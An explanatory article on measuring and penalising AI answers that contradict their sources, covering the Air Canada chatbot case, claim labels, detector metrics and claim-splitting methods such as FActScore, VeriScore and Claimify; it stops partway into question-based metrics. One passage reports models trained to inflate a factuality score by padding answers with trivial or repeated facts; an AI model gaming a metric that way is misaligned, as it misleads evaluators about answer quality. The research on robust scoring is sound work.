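# Detecting and Penalising Answers That Contradict Their Source Documents

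## What it means for an answer to agree with its source

Language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, often answer from documents, such as a company's policy pages or web pages that a search engine has just found. These documents are the answer's source. Source agreement, which researchers more often call faithfulness or factual consistency, is the extent to which the source supports the claims in the answer. Researchers measure it because a fluent answer can include claims that contradict the source or appear nowhere in it.

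*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a statement that contradicted its source in this way. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that even customers who had "already travelled" could get the reduced rate if they submitted a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's own policy page, which excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the refund within a week, but Air Canada did not grant it. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed to the link.

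Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and found negligent misrepresentation. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that customers had no duty to check one part of a website against another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

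Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of program its chatbot was, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. The error has the same form either way, and finding it required only comparing the reply with the page it linked to, not knowledge of aviation or contract law. Courts have since dealt with systems that are certainly AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, reported that a Munich court treated AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results, as Google's own words and held the company liable for false claims in them. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

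### Answering from documents

Grounded generation means producing an answer that should rest on a supplied source. In the simplest case, a person supplies the document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this case with 1,719 tasks, each containing a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word pieces), a request, and an instruction to answer from the document alone. In one task, the document covers the legal treatment of medical marijuana in different American federal courts, and the request is to report what the First Circuit concluded. A model may have learned about that court in training, but under the test's rules it must ignore that knowledge, even where the document conflicts with it.

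More often a program finds the documents. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, a name introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). A search component picks the passages that look most relevant to the user's question from a collection such as a company's help pages or the web. The program then adds those passages to the model's input alongside the question, and the model writes its answer from the combined text. The model can still draw on what it learned in training, and it can also misread the passages.

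Developers adopted retrieval partly to reduce hallucination, meaning fluent output without a basis. Retrieval helps, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval-based systems, cites hallucination rates of up to 33% in legal research tools whose vendors had claimed otherwise. The survey attributes such hallucinations to passages that are on topic but lack the needed fact, documents that conflict with one another, and models' tendency to overlook material in the middle of a long input.

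In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) provide the best figures for a system in mass use. They put 55,393 trending queries to Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026, split the resulting AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages its overview cited. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims. Another 7.0% had no counterpart in the text the researchers could retrieve, but this is roughly an upper bound on unsupported claims because their crawler may have missed relevant text. The 4.1% rate is low for a single reader, but it amounts to a large number of conflicting claims because the service has more than two billion users.

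### Agreement with the source and correctness

An answer agrees with its source if it matches the document, whereas its correctness depends on whether it matches the world. Sources can be wrong and can leave out true statements, so an answer can agree with its source, be correct, do both, or do neither.

In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) use the example of a news text that says American regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives 2019 agrees with the text and is correct, while one that gives 2021 contradicts the text and is wrong. Agreement and truth do not always coincide, as an example from *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), shows. An invented document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and the user asks where the Games took place according to the document.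 The answer "Mars" is false but agrees with the document. Bang and colleagues count "Paris", which is true but contradicts the document, as a hallucination, and it is the wrong answer for a user who asked what the document says.

A true claim may also be absent from the source without contradicting it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a model's summary of a BBC article about the London mayoral election. The model added the correct year, 2016, which the article did not contain.

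Researchers disagree about whether an addition of this sort is a fault. Maynez and colleagues would accept it where it improves the summary and fits both the document and background knowledge, as when a sports report draws on an understanding of the game. But over 90% of the added material in their systems' summaries was wrong. Those systems date from 2020, so the rate is little guide to current ones. Ji and colleagues observe that tolerance varies with the task, and is low for summaries but higher for open-ended conversation, where engaging the user also matters. In the test by Jacovi and colleagues, the instruction rules out outside knowledge. Letting the instruction decide seems right. When a model answers questions about one company's refund policy, what it has learned about other companies' refunds is a likely source of error.

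Checking whether an answer agrees with its source has a practical advantage over checking whether it is true, because the source is already available for comparison. Checking truth requires an outside authority, which Bang and colleagues note can be hard to define and even controversial. However, an answer that agrees perfectly with its source can still be false if the source is wrong. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the pages an AI Overview cites was largely independent of how faithfully its claims matched those pages, so someone who wants true answers has to check both.

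### What the older terms mean

Much of the literature uses the terms faithfulness and factuality instead. Ji and colleagues define faithfulness as staying consistent with the source and factuality as being true to the world, although they mention earlier work that treated the source itself as the "fact", which made the two terms equivalent. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the terms distinct but broadens faithfulness to include consistency with the user's instructions and with the model's own earlier text.

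"Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination are harder to interpret because their meaning varies between papers. The table maps them to the labels contradicted (the claim cannot be true if the source is true) and unsupported (the source neither confirms nor rules out the claim).

| Work | Intrinsic hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Misuses material from the document: contradicted or unsupported | Adds material absent from the document: mostly unsupported, sometimes contradicted |
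| Ji and colleagues | Contradicted | Unsupported |
| Bang and colleagues | Inconsistent with the input: contradicted or unsupported | Inconsistent with the training data, and the input settles it neither way |

Two summaries of the mayoral article show how much the oldest usage differs from the labels. One called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London. Maynez and colleagues class this as intrinsic because Khan and the mayoralty both appear in the article, yet their stated objection is only that the article does not confirm the claim. Another summary changed Zac Goldsmith's name to "Nigel Goldsmith". That counts as extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the article, although most readers would say that the article contradicts it. Rates of "intrinsic hallucination" from different papers therefore cannot be compared without checking how each paper defines the term.

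### Entailment and the three labels

All these terms are based on entailment. One text entails another when a reader of the first would conclude that the second is true. Logicians use a stricter standard, in which the conclusion must be true in every case where the premises are. Language researchers accept what a typical person would infer, since ordinary documents leave much unsaid. Entailment is directional. "The fee is 10 euros" entails "there is a fee", but a reader can't infer the amount from the fact that there is a fee.

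Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned this into a test that annotators can apply. Given a statement *s* and a passage *P*, annotators judge whether an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". In their example, the passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of the album *Wonderwall Music*, November 1968. The passage doesn't give Harrison's age, but the statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes because the hearer can work it out from the dates.

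Other inferences require the hearer to know or assume more. Suppose a source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and an answer says that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy is 558 minutes long. The sum is right, but the hearer must know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the times refer to the cinema versions. Rashkin and colleagues list this as a difficult case, and it shows that "a typical reader" is a somewhat flexible standard. Their test deliberately leaves the truth of the passage to other measures.

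A claim is *supported* if the source, read normally, entails it, meaning the source shows it to be true. It is *contradicted* if it cannot be true when the source is true. It is *unsupported* if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Contradicted and unsupported claims can be hard to tell apart, for instance when a source omits something it would be expected to mention.

An invented refund policy illustrates the labels. The source reads: "Passengers can get a refund on a ticket within 30 days of purchase. The company charges a fee of 10 euros. Passengers must make the request before departure." A customer asks how refunds work, and the model gives an answer containing five claims: "You can get a refund within 30 days of buying your ticket, for a fee of 10 euros. You can make the request after departure, and the money arrives within a week."

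| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. Refunds are available within 30 days of purchase | Supported | The source has the same rule |
| B. There is a fee | Supported | A fee of 10 euros is a fee |
| C. The fee is 10 euros | Supported | The source has the same amount |
| D. Passengers can make the request after departure | Contradicted | The request must come before departure |
| E. The money arrives within a week | Unsupported | The source gives no payment time |

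Claim D is a small version of Air Canada's error, and a customer who acts on it loses the refund. Claim E is unsupported but may well be true, for example if the company usually pays within three days. Claim C is supported, but it would be false if the company had raised the fee to 15 euros last month and forgotten to update the page. By a simple count, three of the five claims are supported, or 60%. Jacovi and colleagues apply a stricter rule, under which a single ungrounded claim makes the whole answer inaccurate, so either D or E alone would fail it.

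### Measuring a detector of bad claims

Software that applies these labels also makes mistakes. Suppose human annotators have labelled 1,000 claims and found 100 of them bad, meaning contradicted or unsupported. A detector flags 120 of the same claims as bad, and 80 of those are.

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are bad: 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of bad claims that the detector flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%. Each is easy to raise at the other's expense. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, and one that flags only the single most blatant error has perfect precision. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean,

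F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which stays low if either of them is low. Here it comes to 73%.

None of these three figures counts the good claims that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. Plain accuracy, the share of all claims that the detector gets right, does count them, but it is misleading when bad claims are rare. A detector that never flags anything would be 90% accurate on this set. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of bad claims flagged and the share of good claims left unflagged. The example detector left 860 of the 900 good claims unflagged, about 96%, so its balanced accuracy is 88%. The detector that never flags anything gets 50%, the same as random guessing.

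Jacovi and colleagues compared prompts for judge models, which are language models that grade another model's answers, by checking their verdicts on whole answers against human ones. With one prompt, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged 83.7% of the answers correctly but passed 98.4% of the inaccurate ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accurate answers and on inaccurate ones, works out at 50%. With another prompt, its overall accuracy fell to 80.5%, but it caught about two thirds of the inaccurate answers and its balanced accuracy rose to 75%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has since replaced the judges and kept the test prompts.

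Precision also depends on how common bad claims are, which matters when a detector moves from a test set to real traffic. Suppose the example detector keeps its 80% recall and its false-alarm rate but is run on text where only 4.1% of claims are bad, the share of conflicting claims that Xu and colleagues found in AI Overviews. Its precision drops from 67% to about 43%, so most of its flags are now false alarms, although its balanced accuracy does not change.

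Two differences in usage can confuse readers of this literature. First, Jacovi and colleagues treat an accurate answer as the "positive" case, so a false positive in their results is a bad answer judged accurate, whereas for a detector of bad claims it is a good claim flagged as bad. Second, some researchers use precision and recall to describe answers as well as detectors. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, do both. When they grade long answers, precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, and recall compares the number of supported claims with a fixed quota of 32. This recall is closer to coverage, the share of the needed information that an answer contains.

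To score an answer against its source, an evaluator first splits the answer into claims. A person or a program then compares each claim with the source and labels it supported, contradicted or unsupported. A formula turns the labels into a score. It adds one point for each supported claim and subtracts a set number of points, called the penalty weight, for each contradicted one. Finally, the evaluator weighs that score against the answer's other merits, such as coverage.

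## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. If the whole answer is graded pass or fail, one with a single wrong date gets the same grade as one that is entirely invented. Splitting the answer into claims lets an evaluator distinguish the two and locate the error.

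People who judge a whole text at once also overlook errors in it. Under the usual definition, a summary agrees with its source only if every sentence does, but most test sets record a single human label per summary. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models judge summaries from four test sets sentence by sentence and compared the verdicts with the human labels. On two of the sets, the human labels followed the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the lowest verdict, whichever model did the judging. On the other two, this was true for three of the five models. People seem to pass a summary that is mostly right. Because the models made mistakes on 10% to 29% of sentences, an annotator reviewed 78 sentences that all five had flagged in summaries that people had passed, and found real errors in 61 of them.

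A model that checks a compound claim in one pass can make a similar mistake. *CREDENCE* (2026) notes that strong evidence for two parts of the claim can outweigh a contradiction of the third.

### The steps

A language model usually splits the answer, following a prompt with worked examples. It first selects the statements that can be checked. Suppose the refund answer from the previous section had opened with "Good news, refunds are easy!" No policy page can confirm that, so the model leaves it out.

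Next, the splitter resolves ambiguity. In the answer, the money arrives "within a week", which could mean a week from the request or from the company's approval. If the rest of the conversation does not make this clear, the splitter has to guess, keep the vague wording or set the sentence aside.

The splitter then restores context that a claim would lose on its own. "You can make the request after departure" makes sense only next to a sentence about refunds, so "the request" becomes "the refund request". Dates and conditions matter even more than pronouns. The refund policy supports "Passengers cannot request a refund after departure" but contradicts "Passengers cannot request a refund". Finally, the splitter writes each claim as a separate sentence.

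### FActScore and VeriScore

Min and colleagues gave the approach its current form. Their unit is the atomic fact, a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted the split and annotators corrected it. Other annotators then checked each fact against Wikipedia. The score of an answer is

FActScore = supported facts / all facts.

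InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. These systems date from early 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. In all three systems' biographies, later facts were wrong more often than earlier ones. Human checking cost $4 per biography because each contained 26 to 41 facts on average. Min and colleagues therefore automated both steps, and the best automatic version for each system came within two percentage points of the human score.

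The formula gives every fact equal weight and treats contradicted and unsupported facts the same. It also favours short answers, so many users add a length penalty.

Biographies suit this method because nearly every sentence in them states a fact. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) showed the problems with using it on other kinds of text. FActScore's splitter does not resolve pronouns, so it produces claims like "His notable film credits include The Game", which can't be checked without knowing who "his" refers to. It also extracts opinions and hypothetical examples, and FActScore then lowers the answer's score when no evidence supports them. Some assertions cannot be split into atomic claims without losing their meaning, such as the assertion that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct.

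VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. Song and colleagues define these as descriptions of a single event or state, with every modifier needed to identify it. The splitter works on one sentence at a time but is also given up to three sentences before that one and one after, so it can fill in names while extracting claims.

Three annotators compared the resulting lists with those of SAFE, a 2024 pipeline that reuses FActScore's splitting prompt and then revises the claims. They favoured SAFE in only 26 of 360 judgements. They objected to trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number", and to four overlapping claims about one museum, all from the same text. VeriScore's splitter also adapts to the kind of text, finding about two claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in short stories.

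### Claimify and its criteria

Annotators in that comparison looked for unverifiable content in the lists. A splitter can do well on such a test and still miss claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, proposed three criteria for judging any splitter, along with their own splitter, Claimify.

The first criterion is entailment. If the answer is true, every claim taken from it must also be true. This rules out claims that the splitter invented or distorted.

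The second is coverage, which here means how much of the answer's verifiable information the claims capture and whether they leave out the unverifiable part. Metropolitansky and Larson measure it element by element. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has three elements, and only the two numbers are verifiable. A splitter that returns "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" correctly identifies the sentence as factual but gets all three elements wrong, because it keeps "iconic" and drops both numbers.

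The third criterion is decontextualization, or whether a claim includes the context it needs. Earlier researchers asked annotators whether a claim was understandable on its own, which Metropolitansky and Larson consider too subjective. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but the original sentence concerned a podcast about electric vehicles. A checker that finds evidence that Smith opposes AI regulation might reject the claim even though the original sentence was correct. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence for both versions, and compare the verdicts. Missing context counts as a fault if it changes the verdict, or if the evidence for the short version does not support the full one.

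They deliberately leave out atomicity because splitting has no clear stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" yields two claims, but one could split further, into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

Claimify takes a question and its answer, splits the answer into sentences, and gives the model each sentence with some of its neighbours as context. In the selection stage, the model discards sentences with nothing verifiable in them and rewrites mixed ones to keep only the verifiable part. In the disambiguation stage, the model checks for referential and structural ambiguity. A sentence is referentially ambiguous when it is unclear what a word refers to, as in "They will update the policy next year". It is structurally ambiguous when its grammar allows more than one reading. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable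 agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies or one field at each.

The model then judges whether readers who had the question and the context would probably agree on one reading. If so, it rewrites the sentence to express that reading. If not, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any part that was clear. It discarded between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences, depending on the model. In the last stage, the model writes out the claims and puts inferred context in brackets, so a checker can see which words the answer did not state. One example is "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

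Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, in which annotators had labelled 6,490 sentences as factual or not. The table compares it with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, a 2024 method that splits sentences and restores context in a single prompt. Every method used GPT-4o for the splitting.

| Splitter | Claims entailed by the answer | Verifiable elements captured | All elements handled correctly | Claims with no harmful loss of context |
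|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 87.9% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 64.7% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 74.6% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 76.9% | 78.4% |

VeriScore's claims are accurate, but they miss over 40% of what could be checked. That is a serious fault in a system meant to penalise contradictions, since a contradiction that never becomes a claim can't be penalised. SAFE and DnD capture most of the verifiable material but also much of the unverifiable. Claimify's advantage lies mostly in its selection stage. Removing that stage lowered its F1 on elements, averaged over verifiable and unverifiable ones, from 83.7% to 54.4%, while removing disambiguation lowered it to 75.9%. Claimify's gain in context is only about two points, and with Bing instead of Google as the search engine, its result was not statistically distinguishable from VeriScore's.

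The test has weaknesses. Metropolitansky and Larson designed both the criteria and the winning method, used one dataset, and relied on GPT-4o for most of the grading, though they disagreed with only 5 of the 80 entailment verdicts they checked by hand. Claimify also fails to notice when context is missing. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous phrase, so it goes through without a date. Setting ambiguous sentences aside can also miss contradictions, because a sentence may contradict the source under both readings and still receive no label.

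### Splitting into questions and answers

Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, split text more finely than FActScore does. In one of their examples, a news article reports that a man with measles has died and that the cause is still unclear, but a summary says that he died of measles. As a single claim, "The man died of measles" is unsupported, although the article does confirm that he died.

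QASemConsistency breaks a text into relations between a predicate and an argument. A predicate is a word for an event or state, usually a verb, and its arguments are the who, what, where, when and how. Each relation becomes a short question with its answer. In one summary, "Who died? A man" is supported and "How someone died? From measles" is not, so the error is only in the cause. In that summary, 7 of the 12 question-answer pairs are found to be supported, compared with 1 of 5 claims under a FActScore split. A trained program generates most of the pairs, and a language model adds those for statements with "is".

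Three crowdworkers annotated every pair in two steps. They first marked any answer that the source neither mentioned nor implied. If a summary mentioned a woman and the source had no woman in it, this step made every pair with "a woman" as its answer unsupported. The workers then judged the remaining pairs, grouped by predicate. They could use common knowledge to connect the source with a pair, but not as a substitute for the source. Given a report that boiling water spilled on Max's hand, they could accept that the water was hotter than 80 degrees, but not the general statement that water boils at 100 degrees, because that can be established from common knowledge alone.

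The resulting dataset has 3,098 pairs from news summaries, biographies and the answers of AI search engines. Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.72 on the summaries, 0.78 on the biographies and 0.67 on the search answers. Earlier projects had reached 0.58 when annotators labelled sentences and 0.35 when they highlighted words, though the comparison is loose because the texts and tasks differ. In ten of the 74 news summaries, the crowdworkers found unsupported pairs even though an earlier dataset had labelled those summaries fully supported. A review found errors in seven of the ten. According to one summary, the United States had suspended talks meant "to broker" a ceasefire in Syria, but according to the source, the talks were meant to sustain one.

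Cattan and colleagues also tested how well models label the pairs. GPT-4o had the highest balanced accuracy, at 75.7% on the summaries, 82.4% on the biographies and 79.2% on the search answers. MiniCheck, a checker with only 770 million parameters, reached 70.4%, 78.0% and 76.3%. The question format seems to help. When the researchers turned the pairs into plain statements, the balanced accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, dropped by three to six points.

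The pairs could still be finer. If a source mentions John's red car and an answer says that his blue car was damaged, the method rejects the whole pair "What was damaged? John's blue car", although only the colour is wrong.

### How the split changes the score

All these methods report the share of units that are supported, so the choice of unit changes the score. In the refund example, "There is a fee" (B) and "The fee is 10 euros" (C) are separate claims, and 3 of 5 claims are supported, which gives a score of 0.60. If a splitter merges B and C into "There is a fee of 10 euros", 2 of 4 claims are supported and the score falls to 0.50, even though the answer and the source are the same. If it keeps B and C separate and also extracts "The company sells tickets", 4 of 6 claims are supported and the score rises to 0.67.

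The number of claims depends on the splitting method. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, cite averages from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that FActScore also changes with the splitter. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same splitter. The paper recommends discarding any claim that the original sentence does not entail, which removed an average of 1.2 out of 43.5 claims for its own splitter. Replacing human splitters with a model seems less risky, since ChatGPT and human annotators in *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) split 211 of 277 sentences into the same number of claims.

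A model can also inflate its score by padding its answer with trivial truths. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, point out that repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would earn a perfect score. They trained two small models to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts. Mistral 7B's FActScore rose from 54.0% for its normal biographies to 83.0% for uninformative ones and 78.0% for repetitive ones. Even GPT-2, a 2019 model with little factual knowledge, reached 82.2% with uninformative text.

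Their remedy, Core, filters the claims before anyone checks them. It keeps a set in which no claim entails another, and it prefers informative claims. To measure informativeness, it starts from statements that hold for almost any subject, such as "this person exists" in a biography. The weight of a claim *c* is

w(c) = −log P(c | obvious statements),

so a claim that the obvious statements make nearly certain has a weight close to zero. In the experiments, Core dropped such claims altogether. With Core, Mistral's normal biographies scored 49.6%, its uninformative ones 36.2% and its repetitive ones 21.9%, while GPT-2's uninformative text fell to 0.7%. On the refund answer, Core would drop B because C entails it, and the score would be 0.50 whether or not the splitter had merged them.

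As a side effect, Core lowered the score of Mistral's normal answers to medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%. Still, a filter like this seems necessary wherever a model can learn what raises its score.

### Claims that lose their context

Isolated claims can match the wrong evidence. In an example from Gunjal and Durrett, an answer about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim that Ann Jansson won the medal is checked alone, a page about a namesake can appear to support it. But if the splitter adds too much context, such as her date of birth and her club, the claim fails against any document that omits either detail. Gunjal and Durrett call a claim molecular if it identifies its subject uniquely with as little added context as possible.

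They measured both risks. On 726 claims about people who share a name, a checker was right about 68.7% of atomic facts without added context and about 73% to 76% of claims with restored context, depending on the method. In a separate test, a simple prompt for restoring context added needless detail that could make an otherwise supported claim fail the check in 9.6% of cases. SAFE's stricter prompt did so in 1.7%. Their own prompt has the model first decide whether a name is ambiguous and then add one distinguishing detail, such as a profession. Metropolitansky and Larson object that this relies on the model's own knowledge of the person, which may be wrong. The objection is stronger when the source is fixed, because the added detail may not appear in it.

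A splitter can also drop qualifiers because its prompt tells it to. The splitting prompt in *VeriGraph* (2026) instructs the model to remove "purely rhetorical or hedging text". Given an answer that a refund may arrive within a week, a splitter that follows this instruction could produce the claim that the refund will arrive within a week. A source that gives ten days as the usual time would then contradict the claim.

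*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps the qualifiers but scores them separately. It splits "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" into a core statement about the population and two qualifiers, one for the year and one for the territory. If only the year is wrong, two of the three units still count as supported, whereas VeriScore would reject the whole claim. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human ones by 0.082 on average, a small improvement on VeriScore's 0.090. Partial credit does not suit every error, however. In the refund answer, the core of claim D, that passengers can make the request, is true, and the only error is the qualifier "after departure". TriQua would therefore give the claim half credit, even though a customer who relied on it could lose the refund.

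### When splitting is worth it

Splitting seems to make the score more informative, but it is less clear that it makes the checker more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the small checker mentioned above, tested splitting on claims that each contained two to four atomic facts. Splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, had mixed effects on smaller checkers, and multiplied the cost by two to four. The paper advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

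Studies disagree on whether splitting helps verify numerical claims. In *QuanTemp* (2024), splitting improved verification, mainly for partly correct claims, because it led to better evidence for each part. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting made verification worse. Some of the sub-questions concerned side issues and drew the model's reasoning away from the fact in dispute. The model could also try several lines of reasoning per claim, which already provided much of what splitting is supposed to add.

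The quality of the evidence explains part of the disagreement. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when each sub-claim came with its own evidence. When the same evidence was repeated for every sub-claim, F1 barely rose on that dataset and fell by 0.07 on another. Checking claims against one supplied document is closer to the second case, so splitting will probably add little accuracy unless the document is long enough for each claim to need its own passage.

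The right size of claim also depends on the checker, according to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), which uses the checker's confidence to decide how finely to split. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trains the splitter to suit a particular checker. Its splitter, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, had the highest average balanced accuracy of those compared, at 71.4%. The paper also suggests that splitting too finely adds noise.

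The most obvious objection to splitting an answer into claims is that checking it takes more calls and more time. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore needs about 60 calls and 100 seconds to process one answer of 14 sentences: 14 calls to extract 23 claims, then a search and a check for each claim. The searches are unnecessary when the source is supplied, but that still leaves 37 calls, compared with one call to check the whole answer at once.

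Errors in how claims fit together are a more fundamental problem, because no amount of computing removes them. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a biography of Dick Hanley that blends a football figure with a swimmer of the same name. Wikipedia supports every atomic fact, so the FActScore is 100%, yet the paragraph describes a person who never existed. Cattan and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own method, which treats "John missed the train and arrived late" and "John arrived late and missed the train" as equivalent, although the second reverses cause and effect.

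These objections apply more to very fine splitting than to splitting in general. The tests in *MiniCheck* began with short claims, and Liu and colleagues call direct checking a strong alternative for short, complex ones. In a long answer, though, a checker can miss a wrong detail among dozens of correct ones, as the annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study did. If an evaluator needs only a pass-or-fail verdict on a short answer, such as for a training reward, one direct check takes less compute and is probably about as accurate. For a graded penalty on a longer answer, claims of roughly VeriScore's size, with their conditions attached, are a sensible unit. The checker should see the full answer next to each claim, and one further check of the whole answer can look for merged identities and reversed causes.

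## Testing whether the source supports a claim

After splitting an answer into claims, an evaluator can check each claim against the source using entailment classifiers, question-based metrics, small models trained for the task, or prompted judge models. Most of these tests label a claim only as supported or not supported, so they don't distinguish claims the source contradicts from claims it merely fails to support.

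An example can show how they differ. Suppose the refund policy from the earlier sections is now 60 sentences long. Sentence 4 reads "A standard ticket costs 45 euros." Sentence 52 reads "For a refund, the company returns the ticket price minus a fee of 10 euros." An answer contains the claim "A passenger gets 35 euros back for a standard ticket." The source supports this claim because 45 − 10 = 35, but neither sentence is enough alone, and the number 35 appears nowhere in the policy. A good test would accept the claim and reject the same claim with 40 euros instead of 35.

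### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs a probability for each of three possibilities: the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers call this task natural language inference and have usually trained such classifiers on large collections of labelled sentence pairs. The simplest way to test a claim with one is to enter the whole source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis.

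This worked badly with the early classifiers. In pilot experiments for *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) found that the classifiers failed on documents of 50 sentences or more, which they attributed to the classifiers having been trained on single sentences. The classifiers could also fail on short sources. In one example, the last sentence of a three-sentence summary has no basis in the four-sentence source, but the classifier, given both texts whole, put the probability of entailment at 0.91.

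Their remedy was to make the test resemble the training. A program splits both texts into sentences, runs the classifier on every pair, and stores the entailment probabilities in a matrix. For the same example, the matrix is:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
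| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

If E(i, j) is the probability that source sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*, then

support(j) = the largest E(i, j) over all source sentences i.

This gives 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the third sentence now stands out. The simpler version of SummaC averages the three values into a score of 0.67 for the summary. An evaluator who wants a verdict on each claim can skip the averaging.

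Taking the maximum means that one mistaken high probability is enough to pass a bad sentence. A second version therefore uses the whole column. It sorts the probabilities into 50 bins and learns from 10,000 artificial examples how much weight to give each bin. This raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4% on six sets of news summaries.

Comparing single sentences also fails on claims that combine two source sentences, so Laban and colleagues tried larger blocks of source text. The simpler version, with a classifier trained on one standard set of sentence pairs, reached 57.4% when the premise was the whole source, 65.2% with paragraphs, 71.2% with two-sentence blocks and 70.3% with single sentences. Also training the classifier on VitaminC, a set of claims paired with slightly different versions of Wikipedia sentences, removed most of the problem that the matrix was designed to solve.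 All four figures were then between 72.1% and 73.1%, and the whole source did best.

Later classifiers generally use larger pieces of the source. AlignScore, a 2023 model with 355 million parameters, splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores the claim against each chunk and keeps the highest score. It can therefore combine evidence from neighbouring sentences in the same chunk, but not from different chunks. Sentences 4 and 52 of the refund page would be in different chunks, and neither chunk alone establishes the refund for a standard ticket. The classifier will therefore probably reject both the 40-euro and 35-euro versions of the claim, although the page supports the 35-euro version.

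### Asking questions of both texts

Question-based metrics start from the answer's details. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, describe the procedure in four steps:

1. A program picks out short spans of the answer, such as names and dates, and generates a question for each span that the span answers.
2. A question-answering model looks for the answer to each question in the source, and returns either a span of the source or "no answer".
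3. The program compares the two answers to each question.
4. It combines the comparisons into one score.

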